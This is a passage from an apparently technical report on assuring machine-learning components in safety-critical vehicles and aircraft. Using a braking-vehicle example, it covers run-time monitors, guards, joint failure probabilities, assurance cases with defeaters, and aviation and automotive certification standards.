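The last row is the network's guarantee, which the controller assumes. Păsăreanu and her colleagues can generate an assumption about the estimates alone, but it is often too strict to be useful.

A monitor also has to report in time. If fog arrives just as an obstacle comes into view at 19 m, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s has 0.9 s before it is 10 m from the obstacle. In that time, the monitor has to detect the fog and the brakes have to take hold. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that calculates a region including every state the system could soon reach, and checks the conditions for safety there.

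The vehicle does not always have to stop when an assumption fails. Suppose a wet road halves the guaranteed deceleration to 2.5 m/s². At 7.5 m/s or less, the vehicle travels at most 3.75 m before the brakes take hold and another 11.25 m while stopping, which adds up to the 15 m available. The designer can therefore write an abnormal contract for wet roads that limits speed to 7.5 m/s.

The difficulty is the change from one contract to the other. A vehicle that slows gently from 10 m/s at 1 m/s² takes 2.5 s to reach the new limit, and neither contract covers that period if the road is already slippery. The monitor must therefore detect rain before grip is lost, or the vehicle must slow down whenever rain is likely.

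A monitor's output can also be uncertain. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) have each monitor report the probability that its assumption holds. They calibrate the monitors, so that assumptions given a probability of 90% hold about 90% of the time, and then combine the probabilities into a confidence that the safety guarantee still applies. For example, if each of the five street assumptions has a probability of 98%, the union bound gives a probability of at least 90% that all five hold. In two case studies, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations.

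### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

The vehicle cannot measure the network's error, so designers often monitor a signal that might accompany it. An *out-of-distribution detector* compares each input with the training data and rejects any that differ too much, because networks tend to perform worse on unfamiliar data.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of monitor and apply them to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

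- A monitor of the *operational design domain*, the conditions for which the system was designed, checks that the aircraft's position and angles are within set limits for an approach. Monitors of this kind mostly use explicit rules, so engineers can verify them.
- An out-of-distribution detector measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is at the extreme end of the range found in training.
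- A monitor of the *model scope* compares the network's internal values with those recorded when it was correct.

The position check cannot detect a blurred lens, because blur changes the image but not the aircraft's position. The out-of-distribution detector might catch the blur, but a network can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one. Dario and colleagues cite earlier work that found such detection is at best a rough proxy for errors.

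Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, ran an object detector on 2,693 everyday photographs and counted an image as unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it. They then tested whether three out-of-distribution methods could pick out the unsafe images. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen unsafe image a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen safe one. The three methods scored between 52.5% and 54.3%, where random guessing would score 50%.

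They also trained a monitor on examples of the detector's failures. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of a large general-purpose vision network.

| | AUROC | People detected in accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 64.3% |
| Three out-of-distribution methods | 52.5–54.3% | 65.1–65.5% |
| Monitor trained on failures | 92.9% | 84.5% |

The last column uses a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. The comparison favours the trained monitor because, unlike the other methods, it learned from labelled failures. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and report that a simpler monitor trained on the same labels reached only 69.1%.

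Even with the best monitor, the detector missed about one person in six in the images that the monitor accepted. The results were much weaker on unfamiliar kinds of image. Detection rose from 66.1% to 71.4% in bad weather, and averaged 34.2% over six unfamiliar domains, including weather, cartoons and sketches. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and novel images, but its results do not support this figure for novel ones. On sketches, two of the out-of-distribution methods did better than the trained monitor, which suggests that unfamiliarity is a more useful warning when the change is extreme.

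An out-of-distribution detector therefore cannot replace the 2 m bound. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats such detectors as only one part of run-time monitoring, which should also cover the sensors, data flow and the model's response time.

### Guards

A guard can override or replace the learned component's command. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to assure a simple guard rather than the learned component, so that the safety argument needs only weak claims about the learned component. A well-known version of this design in control engineering is the Simplex architecture, in which a verified backup controller overrides unsafe actions.

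The clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a permitted part of the airspace. An AI system flies the aircraft, a conventional navigation system measures its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft is about to leave the permitted area. The navigation and guidance systems don't use machine learning, so engineers can assure both in the usual way.

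The guard can take over gradually by using a *control barrier function*, which changes the command little by little as the system approaches a limit. Suppose a drone's speed towards the boundary, in metres per second, may be at most half its distance from the boundary in metres. A drone flying towards the boundary at 10 m/s starts to slow down 20 m away. It decelerates at 5 m/s² at first and then more gently, and never reaches the boundary. Engineers have added such a guard to the flight controls of a fixed-wing aircraft, where it blends the pilot's commands with safe ones.

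A guard also needs its own source of information, or it will share the network's perception errors. The independent radar in the braking example is such a source, but it offers no protection when the brakes fail or the road is wet.

### When the network and the guard fail together

The system fails when the network and the guard both fail on the same demand, meaning an occasion when the vehicle has to stop. The probability is

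P(both fail) = P(network fails) × P(guard fails, given that the network fails).

Suppose each fails once in 1,000 demands.

| How the guard behaves when the network fails | Both fail |
|---|---|
| It fails as often as on any other demand (independence) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| It fails in one case out of ten | 1 in 10,000 |
| It always fails | 1 in 1,000 |

The middle row does not require a shared part. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, perhaps because of heavy spray, and neither component fails on the rest. On difficult demands, each fails one time in ten, independently of the other. Each component still fails once in 1,000 demands overall, but both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, or one in 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby call multiplying the failure rates "simplistic" because some situations are hard to interpret, and different components may all get them wrong.

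They add that no feasible test can validate independence, though tests can support modest confidence in it. By the 3/n rule, testers need about 30 network failures, all handled correctly by the guard, to show with 95% confidence that the guard fails in at most one in ten network failures. If the network fails once per 1,000 demands, that takes about 30,000 demands. Showing that the guard fails in at most one in 1,000 network failures takes about 3,000 network failures, or 3 million demands.

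A very simple guard allows a different argument. Suppose engineers are 99% confident that its design has no faults. Even if a faulty guard failed every time the network did, the probability of both failing would be at most 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000. This calculation doesn't assume that the failures are independent, but it covers only design faults. The probability of a broken radar or a false assumption about the road has to be estimated separately.

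### False alarms

A monitor or guard that intervenes too often makes the system useless, and people may switch it off. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* says a good monitor should improve safety without reducing availability. Dario and colleagues measure both effects. *Safety gain* covers the dangerous cases the monitor rejects, *residual hazard* covers the dangerous cases it accepts, and *availability cost* covers the safe cases it rejects.

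When failures are rare, a monitor can reduce availability a lot for each error it catches. Suppose a network is wrong on 100 of 100,000 images, and a monitor catches 90% of the errors but rejects 5% of the correct answers. It catches 90 errors and misses 10, but also rejects 4,995 correct answers, so fewer than 2 in 100 alarms are real. At ten images per second, the vehicle would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response to a real error.

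Simple guards have the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss automatic emergency braking, which can use a basic sensor such as radar. It is feasible to assure for a narrow task such as avoiding forward collisions on highways, but it may brake for a harmless object or for an obstacle the main system was already planning to steer around. The main system can avoid triggering it by driving more cautiously, but then the guard affects the vehicle's behaviour even when it does not intervene.

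Nuclear power plants use an intermediate layer to reduce such interventions. A limitation system tries to keep the plant running within safe limits, and an assured shutdown system acts only if this fails. In a car, the middle layer could use machine learning. If the main system planned to drive over an object it had classified as a cardboard box, the middle layer might change lanes early, before the emergency system slammed on the brakes. If the emergency system would intervene on one demand in 100 without this layer, and the layer resolves nine out of ten of those cases, the rate falls to one in 1,000. The safety claim still depends only on the emergency system.

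### When no safe fallback exists

A guard must act while its fallback can still succeed. The braking vehicle needs up to 15 m to stop from 10 m/s, including the 0.5 s delay. If a pedestrian steps out 8 m ahead, the vehicle can still hit them at about 8.4 m/s. Only a lower speed beforehand would prevent the collision, so the guard would have to limit speed wherever someone might step out.

Stopping can be dangerous. Emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision, and San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. An aircraft in flight cannot stop. For the taxiing aircraft, Pasareanu suggests handing control to the pilot after repeated failed checks. This works only if a pilot is ready to take over, and a driverless taxi has no one on board to do so. The fallback therefore needs its own contract, including the conditions under which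 it is safe.

### Guards that need learned perception

Bloomfield and Rushby call a system *assuredly guarded* if its guard uses no AI or machine learning, and *unassuredly guarded* if it does. The geofenced aircraft is assuredly guarded, but a self-driving car on city streets is hard to guard without learned perception. Conventional sensors and software can detect an object ahead, but they give only a crude picture of a busy junction. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention the opposing argument that the cause of an emergency hardly matters at the last second, because the only useful responses are to brake or swerve. Even then, someone has to show that the guard will choose correctly between them.

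A guard with its own sensors and a separately trained network can detect more hazards and react earlier. Its task might be easier than the main network's. For example, it could detect objects without deciding whether they are cyclists or cars, and leave a wide margin around each. Bloomfield and Rushby think this should improve safety but say it is hard to assure. The two networks can also disagree, which causes more false alarms.

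One suggestion is to divide an autonomous car's operation into narrow situations, such as heavy traffic and open highways, and give each its own conventional guard. Another component then has to recognise the current situation and select the guard. That component may itself need machine learning, but its task is much simpler than full perception. If this is not enough, the designer can change how the system is used. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track does not need a sophisticated perception system to avoid other traffic.

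## Building an assurance case from contracts

Contracts, test records and guards each support part of the argument for the braking vehicle. Whoever decides whether it may carry passengers needs the whole argument in one place, with its weak points visible. An assurance case provides this. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) traces much of the interest in such cases to the explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. The public inquiry concluded that operators should present their safety assessments as a safety case and update it regularly and after any major change.

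### The parts of a case and how to draw them

Suppose a team wants to show that the brakes meet their contract. Its case would contain:

- a *claim*, the statement that needs support: from 10 m/s on a dry road, the vehicle stops within 10 m;
- *evidence*, such as the records of the instrumented track runs;
- an *argument* for why the evidence supports the claim, for instance that the test vehicle had the same brakes and carried the heaviest permitted load;
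- the *context* in which to judge the argument, such as the type of tyre and the slope of the road;
- any *defeaters*, meaning reasons to doubt a step.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, for example that the test vehicle had new tyres. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a run in which the vehicle needed 10.4 m.

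Engineers usually draw the case as a tree with the main claim at the top. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles hold claims, circles hold evidence, and parallelograms hold strategies, the ways of supporting a claim. An oval holds the justification, which explains why a strategy is valid in this context. McGeorge and Glomsrud consider the justification essential because without it a reader cannot tell whether the conclusion follows. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has fewer kinds of node. An argument node joins each claim to the subclaims or evidence below it and includes the justification.

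### From contracts to modules

McGeorge and Glomsrud start from a diagram of the contracts that shows which guarantee or outside condition discharges each assumption, much like the dependency graph described earlier. They translate it into a case as follows:

1. Write a module for each component's contract. It argues from the contract's assumptions to its guarantee.
2. Write a module of the same form for the whole system's contract. Its assumptions include both the outside conditions and the results that the system needs from its parts.
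3. Write a module for each link between contracts. It argues that one part's guarantee, or one of the system's assumptions, implies the assumption that depends on it.
4. Have competent experts check the diagram, and attach it to the system's module as evidence that the contracts fit together.

If every module succeeds, contract theory implies that the system's guarantee holds. The case only has to cite that theory, not repeat it. A brake specialist can therefore write the module for the brakes without learning how to compose contracts.

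The second step changes an earlier method by Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, in which a part's guarantee could support the system's guarantee directly. McGeorge and Glomsrud place an assumption between the two. The vehicle's module then relies on "the vehicle stops within 10 m" rather than on a particular brake unit. If a new supplier delivers a different unit, the team only has to rewrite the brake module and perhaps the link above it.

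### The case for the braking vehicle

The braking example needs four contract modules.

| Module | Argues from | Argues to | Evidence so far | What the contract leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Good visibility | Estimates are within 2 m | 3,000 approaches without a larger error | Whether 3,000 approaches are enough and represent the route |
| Controller and actuator | Estimates within 2 m; obstacle and speed as assumed | The vehicle does not come within 10 m before the brakes take hold | Model check of the software; timing measurements | Whether the code matches the model; how many timings to take, and at what temperatures |
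| Brakes and tyres | Dry road; speed at most 10 m/s | The vehicle stops within 10 m | Track runs | How many runs to make, and with how much tyre wear |
| Vehicle | The five outside conditions; the results from the controller and the brakes | The vehicle stops before it reaches the obstacle | Machine-checked derivation; contract diagram | Who has to check the diagram, and how thoroughly |

It also needs nine link modules. Three connect a guarantee from one contract to another contract, and six connect the outside conditions to the parts that rely on them. Most are trivial because the statements they connect are almost the same.

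The tests support only a bound on the network's failure rate, so the network's module cannot guarantee every estimate. The team therefore has to add a probability to the network's guarantee. This breaks the link to the controller until the team includes the same probability in the controller's contract and the vehicle's guarantee.

The last column of the table marks where contracts don't help. McGeorge and Glomsrud call these matters *field-dependent*, a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, because good evidence about brakes differs from good evidence about a neural network. *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems* (Sljivo, 2018) similarly argues that checking contracts against each other can show that a design meets its requirements, but that showing the real system behaves as designed takes additional evidence.

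### What the contracts leave out

The top claim of a real case would be that the vehicle is acceptably safe on its route, which is much broader than the claim that it stops for a stationary obstacle. To support the broader claim, the team has to add several things that no contract supplies.

The most important is a search for hazards that nobody has specified. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that accidents of modern aircraft have come from safety requirements that did not cover every hazard, and that none has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met those requirements. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements did not cover a fault in a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the airflow.

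The braking contracts have a gap of this kind because they do not cover a rear-end collision after needless braking. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) addresses this hazard in a safety case for a factory vehicle that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. The original case might claim, without giving a reason, that false detections affect performance but not safety. The paper expresses the reason as a formula: if whatever is behind the vehicle keeps at least its own braking distance, it cannot hit the vehicle when the vehicle brakes needlessly. Engineers can then check whether that assumption holds in a particular factory.

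A case can also reserve part of its risk budget for hazards that the analysis missed. *The missing link* presents a template that bounds the probability of a crash caused by wrong perception. The template adds the bounds for known hazardous error patterns to a separate bound for everything else. The paper suggests basing the separate bound on an American catalogue of crash types that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6%. This assumes that data on crashes by human drivers also apply to automated cars, which is doubtful because few human drivers would lose track of a pedestrian the way the software did in the Arizona crash.

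The case must also connect the formal model to the vehicle. For the brakes, the team could survey the steepest slope on the route and repeat the track runs on a similar slope. For the controller, the team needs evidence that the compiled code behaves like the model used in model checking.

Evidence that looks independent may share a fault. Suppose testers use the same laser rangefinder to measure true distances for both the network and the radar. If it reads 1 m too long, both sets of results are wrong in the same way, and the radar gives less protection than claimed. Development and verification also need some separation, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that how much depends on how critical the system is. The case should record who reviewed each step and what qualified them, since McGeorge and Glomsrud's method depends on competent experts having checked the contract diagram.

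Finally, someone has to explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable. The network's tests allow for one failure in 1,000 approaches, so a vehicle that approaches ten obstacles a day could break this contract about once every 100 days. Not every failure would cause a collision, but the contract gives no basis for deciding whether the rate is tolerable. Published methods may not settle this either. AMLAS, a method for structuring safety arguments about machine learning, does not define "sufficiently safe", as Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs point out in an article for KAN, a German body concerned with occupational safety and standards.

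Adler and Kläs describe a proposal with two lines of argument. The first is meant to show that developers have reduced the risk as far as practicable, taking cost into account. The second provides quantitative evidence that the reduction is sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby regard the tolerable level of risk as a social and political question, which includes who bears the risk and who benefits.

### Assurance 2.0

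Bloomfield and Rushby developed a stricter form of assurance case called Assurance 2.0. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they explain that existing cases had worked well for traditional safety-critical systems but were working poorly for autonomous systems based on machine learning.

Assurance 2.0 builds on CAE and allows five kinds of argument step:

- *Concretion* makes a vague claim precise. It could replace "acceptably safe" with "stops for every stationary obstacle on this route".
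- *Decomposition* divides a claim, for instance among the network, the controller and the brakes.
- *Substitution* replaces one claim with another that supports it, such as a claim about the vehicle with a claim about its model.
- *Calculation* obtains one value from others, such as a stopping distance from speed and deceleration.
- *Evidence incorporation* connects a claim to a test, review or analysis.

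The subclaims in a step should together imply the claim above them. A *side-claim* states what else must be true for the implication to hold. When the team divides the stopping claim among three parts, the side-claim is that nothing else in the vehicle can prevent it from stopping. A computer shared with the network could make this false.

Assurance 2.0 also separates what a test measured from what the team wants to conclude. Here the *measured claim* is that no error exceeded 2 m in 3,000 approaches, and the *useful claim* is that the error on this route will exceed 2 m in at most one approach in 1,000. Inferring the second from the first relies on the 3/n rule, so the team has to show that its trials meet that rule's conditions, such as independence.

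#### Weighing evidence

Evidence that fits a claim may fit the opposite claim just as well. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, which they credit to Good, therefore compares the probability of the evidence E when the claim C is true with its probability when C is false:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)].

Suppose the network's failure rate is either one in 10,000 approaches, as the team claims, or one in 1,000. The table shows how well a series of approaches without failure distinguishes between the two.

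| Approaches without failure | Probability if the rate is 1 in 10,000 | Probability if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| 3,000 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 15 |

If both rates seemed equally likely beforehand, 300 perfect approaches raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to only 57%, while 3,000 raise it to 94%. The first increase is small because the worse network is about three-quarters as likely as the better one to complete 300 perfect approaches.

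#### Defeaters and confidence

Reviewers can attach a defeater to any step. As *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains, the affected claim and every claim above it then count as unsupported until someone refutes the defeater or accepts it as a residual doubt. If a reviewer points out that the track runs used new tyres, the team loses support for the brakes' contract, the vehicle's guarantee and the top claim, but the network's module is unaffected. After the team refutes the defeater by repeating the runs with worn tyres, it can keep the defeater in the case so that later reviewers know the doubt has been dealt with.

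A finished case should be *indefeasible*, meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement. Assessors check its logic, estimate probabilities where they can, challenge it with defeaters and examine the residual doubts. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats Bloomfield and Rushby's view that no single measurement can express confidence in a case.

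Indefeasibility is a demanding standard for a learned component because someone can always imagine an obstacle that the network would misjudge. The team can meet it only by weakening the claim, for example to a failure rate on a defined route, or by accepting the possible misjudgment as a residual doubt. The standard also depends on how much the reviewers can imagine.

### Tools that build and check cases

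Sljivo notes that a safety case often costs more to develop than the system itself, which makes automation attractive. His thesis presents an algorithm that fills in argument patterns from contracts and the evidence linked to them. *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) generates a case from a model of the system's architecture, a set of logical rules and the results of other formal analyses. Engineers can therefore regenerate the case when the design changes and avoid keeping an argument about an old design.

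Language models can help write the prose. Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to complete case templates. The results followed the templates but were not as good as experts' work, so they recommended a semi-automatic approach. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this finding may no longer apply.

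*Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Accord, a system for verifying ordinary software. Language models write contracts and proofs for C libraries, and a proof assistant checks the proofs. Across seven cases, Accord proved that 259 functions were free of memory errors, under stated assumptions. People then spent an estimated 26 hours in total checking whether the contracts matched the requirements.

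One of their small examples shows why the links between contracts need to be checked separately. A function that adds an item to a list guaranteed only that it would return a list. The code satisfied this contract, but another function required a list below a certain length, and the guarantee did not ensure this. Strengthening the guarantee to describe the new list exactly solved the problem.

The review also helped find a fault in the library. Accord had written a contract requiring callers to choose an algorithm before supplying random data, although the function's proof did not need this restriction. A reviewer found that the opposite order could make the library read past the end of a block of memory. But Li and colleagues warn that such reviews can miss omissions. In the braking vehicle, this approach could cover the controller's code but not the network.

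#### A case that can block a release

Zhao's 2026 conference paper *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* connects the assurance case to the software that releases new versions of an AI system. Each piece of evidence becomes a *formal safety assertion*, a machine-readable record containing a property, its measured value, the metric, the evidence, the test conditions and a plain-language description. The record also includes a digital fingerprint of the tested file, so evidence about an old version cannot pass as evidence about a new one.

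Three kinds of rule combine these records:

- *propagation* calculates the value for a new file from the values for the files it came from;
- *aggregation* combines values for parts that work side by side;
- *dependency* makes one assertion valid only if certain others have passed.

Before a release, software checks the combined assertions against a written policy and blocks the release if they do not comply.

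Zhao's case study is a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. It starts with 8,000 documents whose factual accuracy is 95%, and the developers add 2,000 with an accuracy of 80%. The propagation rule takes the weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92.

A dependency rule then accepts performance scores for the retrieval model only if its training finished properly, with validation loss (a measure of error) below 0.05 in the last ten rounds. After release, an automatic check of 1,000 answers finds that the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. The policy requires a rate below 3%, so the engineers receive an alert. Because the rate is also above 4%, the software restores the previous version.

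Zhao describes this as one proof of concept and says the method works best with evidence that is certain and easy to quantify. For matters such as ethics, the paper suggests that the policy also require a signed expert review. The case study ends with the return to an earlier version and does not show the software blocking a release.

The combination rules need justification. The 92% is an average over documents, so if half the questions concern the new documents, the material behind the answers is only 87.5% accurate. Zhao also suggests that when two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote, the lower score is a conservative value for the pair. But if the pair is right only when both models are right, the union bound guarantees only 0.4. The monitoring result is also uncertain, because 50 errors in 1,000 answers are consistent with a true error rate of roughly 3.7% to 6.5%, so the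 true rate may not have passed the 4% threshold. Zhao's proposal to add confidence intervals to the records would help with this last problem.

### After the network is retrained

In McGeorge and Glomsrud's method, a team can reuse a module if its assumptions have not changed, and a link if the relation between its two ends has not changed. If developers retrain the braking network, the team has to treat the parts of its case as follows.

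| Part of the case | What the team has to do |
|---|---|
| Network's module | Test again, because the old results describe the old weights |
| Link from network to controller | Argue again only if the 2 m bound or its probability has changed |
| Controller and actuator's module | Keep the model check; measure the delay again if the new network may run more slowly |
| Modules for the brakes and the vehicle | Keep, unless the probability in the guarantee has changed |
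| Monitors that use the network's internal values | Calibrate and test again |
| Claim that the network and radar rarely fail together | Estimate again, because the new network may fail on different occasions |

The delay is easy to overlook because the 0.5 s limit is in the contract for the controller and actuator but includes the time the network takes to process a frame. The team also needs new recordings if the developers retrained the network on those from the old tests.

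*The missing link* reaches a similar conclusion for its probabilistic template. The template's structure depends on the perception task and not on the network, so after retraining, engineers mainly have to recalculate the error rates for individual frames. This may not hold when the driving policy makes allowances for the network's weaknesses. For example, if the vehicle avoided busy roads because the old network performed poorly on them, a better network could change how often the vehicle meets each hazard.

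Cheng and colleagues distinguish three outcomes of a change:

1. All the evidence is still valid, so the team only updates the figures in the case.
2. Some evidence has become invalid, but further work such as collecting more data can restore it.
3. The old argument no longer fits, so people have to restructure it. This could happen if the network used to draw boxes around objects and now labels every pixel, because it can then make different kinds of mistake.

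Their prototype attaches tags such as "braking distance" to each piece of evidence and highlights the items that a change may affect. If the evidence is a formula, software can recalculate it. For example, if the braking vehicle's camera goes from 10 to 20 frames per second and other delays stay the same, the vehicle travels 0.5 m less between frames at 10 m/s, so the distance argument still holds. A search by tag finds only what someone has tagged, so Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating some tests even when all the evidence seems valid, in case the argument has gaps.

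*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) notes that developers have traditionally done this analysis by hand. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists reasons to do it other than retraining, including recalibrated sensors, new firmware, new tasks and newly discovered hazards. It recommends running targeted tests after minor changes and re-evaluating the system when its core behaviour or exposure to hazards changes. It also warns against releasing an update just because its average benchmark score is better. A braking network could have a smaller average error and still overestimate more often at 15 m, where overestimates are most dangerous.

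### Confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and they start from the conclusion that it is safe. This invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Bloomfield and Rushby call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance. Contracts can add to the problem. A reader may think the braking vehicle's case is thorough because the arguments in all 13 modules are complete, although none of them covers a child running into the road.

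Bloomfield and Rushby's main remedy is defeaters, which make looking for doubts part of the work. They also recommend *counter-cases*, which are arguments for the opposite conclusion, and reviews by independent people with different opinions. Their measure of evidence also helps because it gives little weight to results that would be likely even if the claim were false.

These remedies can become routine. For example, a team that writes its own defeaters may choose ones it already knows how to refute. A list of defeaters from other projects could make this harder. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) provides one, based on published safety cases, but leaves tests with users to future work. Bloomfield and Rushby support their approach mainly with experience from critical systems, rather than by comparing cases written with and without it.

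The criticism is still a weak reason to abandon safety cases. A team that submits only test results and a completed checklist can be just as biased, and outsiders then have less of its reasoning to challenge. The criticism is a stronger reason to have the case challenged by someone who does not depend on the system being approved. For the braking vehicle, that person could try to build a case that it will injure someone within a year. They could start with the people who use the street, rather than consider only stationary obstacles.

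## What certification authorities require and accept

Authorities such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) compare an applicant's evidence with published rules and issue a certificate for one product in one configuration. Most of these rules are older than today's neural networks. Some already depend on assumptions and guarantees, usually under other names.

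### Why authorities certify whole aircraft

According to Rushby, in 2001 authorities certified an aeroplane as a whole and had no procedure for certifying its software components separately, although engineers informally reused arguments from one aircraft to the next. Authorities certified the whole aircraft because the danger a part poses depends on the aircraft around it, as Concorde's tyres showed. Rushby also rejected the narrower idea of certifying control software separately from the device it controls. Nobody can judge the software for a thrust reverser without considering what the reverser does to the aircraft.

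There are partial exceptions. Engines and propellers have their own type certificates, and the maker of an altimeter can obtain an authorisation confirming that the instrument meets a minimum standard. Whoever installs it in an aircraft must still show that it is safe there.

When each function had its own computer, each team could develop its case mostly independently. That became harder when manufacturers moved several functions onto shared computers, an arrangement called integrated modular avionics. Rushby proposed certifying each function in the context of the aircraft, using assumptions about the other functions, subject to the conditions on partitioning and failure described earlier.

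### Parts developed against stated assumptions

The committees that Rushby hoped to inform published DO-297 in 2005. Under this guidance, an authority can accept a computing platform first, then an application that runs on it, then the combined system, and finally its installation in an aircraft. Acceptance means the authority acknowledges that a part meets its own stated requirements. The applicant can count this acceptance towards certification, but the part does not receive its own certificate.

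The platform's supplier must document the conditions of use, such as how much memory and processor time an application may take. The integrator must show that the applications stay within those limits. In this report's terms, the authority accepts the platform's guarantee, and the integrator shows that its assumptions hold.

The car industry has a similar arrangement in ISO 26262, its main standard on hazards from faulty electrical and electronic systems. A supplier may sell the same chip to many carmakers without knowing which vehicles will use it. It can develop the chip as a *safety element out of context* by assuming certain safety requirements and a certain surrounding design, and recording both. The integrator must confirm that the assumptions hold in the actual vehicle. If one does not, the integrator must assess the effect and, if necessary, change the vehicle or the chip.

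Suppose a supplier develops the brakes in the braking example for vehicles of up to 1,500 kg, and a carmaker fits them to one of 1,800 kg. With the same braking force, the deceleration falls from 5 to about 4.2 m/s², and the vehicle needs 12 m instead of 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. The brakes work as designed, but the argument for the vehicle fails because nobody confirmed the assumption about weight.

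Neither document requires the mathematics of contracts. Suppliers can state their assumptions in ordinary sentences, and integrators can check them by review. Formal contracts could make that check more reliable, but they would not change who is responsible for it.

### Formal proof and tool qualification

Developers of airborne software follow a standard called DO-178C. It assigns software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The higher the level, the more objectives the developer has to meet.

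A supplement called DO-333 explains how developers can meet some of these objectives with formal proof. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and developers must show that the method is sound. They must describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis, such as those about the range of the data or the behaviour of the target computer. A proof can replace some reviews and tests, but developers still have to run tests on the target computer.

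DO-333 requires assumptions to be stated explicitly. In principle, a developer could use an assume-guarantee proof if they justified the composition rule and discharged each assumption. A proof that used the circular rule would also need evidence of the delay that makes the rule valid.

Software usually produces or checks such proofs, and a fault in that software could hide a fault in the aircraft. A tool needs *qualification*, which is evidence that it is fit for its task, if the developer uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required activity and nobody verifies its output. DO-330 sets out what qualification involves. Tan explains that the amount of qualification required depends on the tool's possible effect on the development process and on the level of the software it supports. There are five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding.

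| What a fault in the tool could do | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the developer also uses the result to justify omitting other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other work omitted | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose the controller in the braking example were level A aircraft software. The model checker would need TQL-5 if it only replaced a manual review of the controller's states. It would need TQL-4 if the team also removed a run-time check because the model checker had shown that a dangerous state was unreachable.

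A program that searches for proofs need not be qualified if a qualified checker examines every proof it finds. EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, applies the same principle to AI-based tools. A tool might not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on its outputs in safety-related work without such a check, it needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

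Tan adds that a qualified tool may still run an unsuitable model. For example, qualifying the software that calculates stress in a wing does not show that its model of the wing is adequate.

### Learned components in aviation

The rules for airborne software call for developers to trace each piece of code to a requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, and their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) explains that this tracing fails for a trained model because nobody can link the details produced in training to a functional need. For instance, no individual weight in the braking network implements "estimate the distance".

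The joint committee has worked on the standard since 2019, and a ballot that closed in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. At that point the committee planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents are due in June 2027.

The draft's first issue covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and do not change after training. Developers still have to analyse the hazards of each function, and they cannot use the standard if the analysis puts the function above level C. A later issue will cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

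This limit affects how designers can use a network in a critical function. When two independent parts protect against the same catastrophic failure, ARP4754A, the existing standard for developing aircraft systems, lets designers assign level A to one and a level no lower than C to the other. A learned component at level C with a conventional guard at level A would fit this pattern, and Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this kind of design. The designers would have to show that the two parts were developed independently enough to avoid a common mistake, but that would not establish how often both fail on the same demand.

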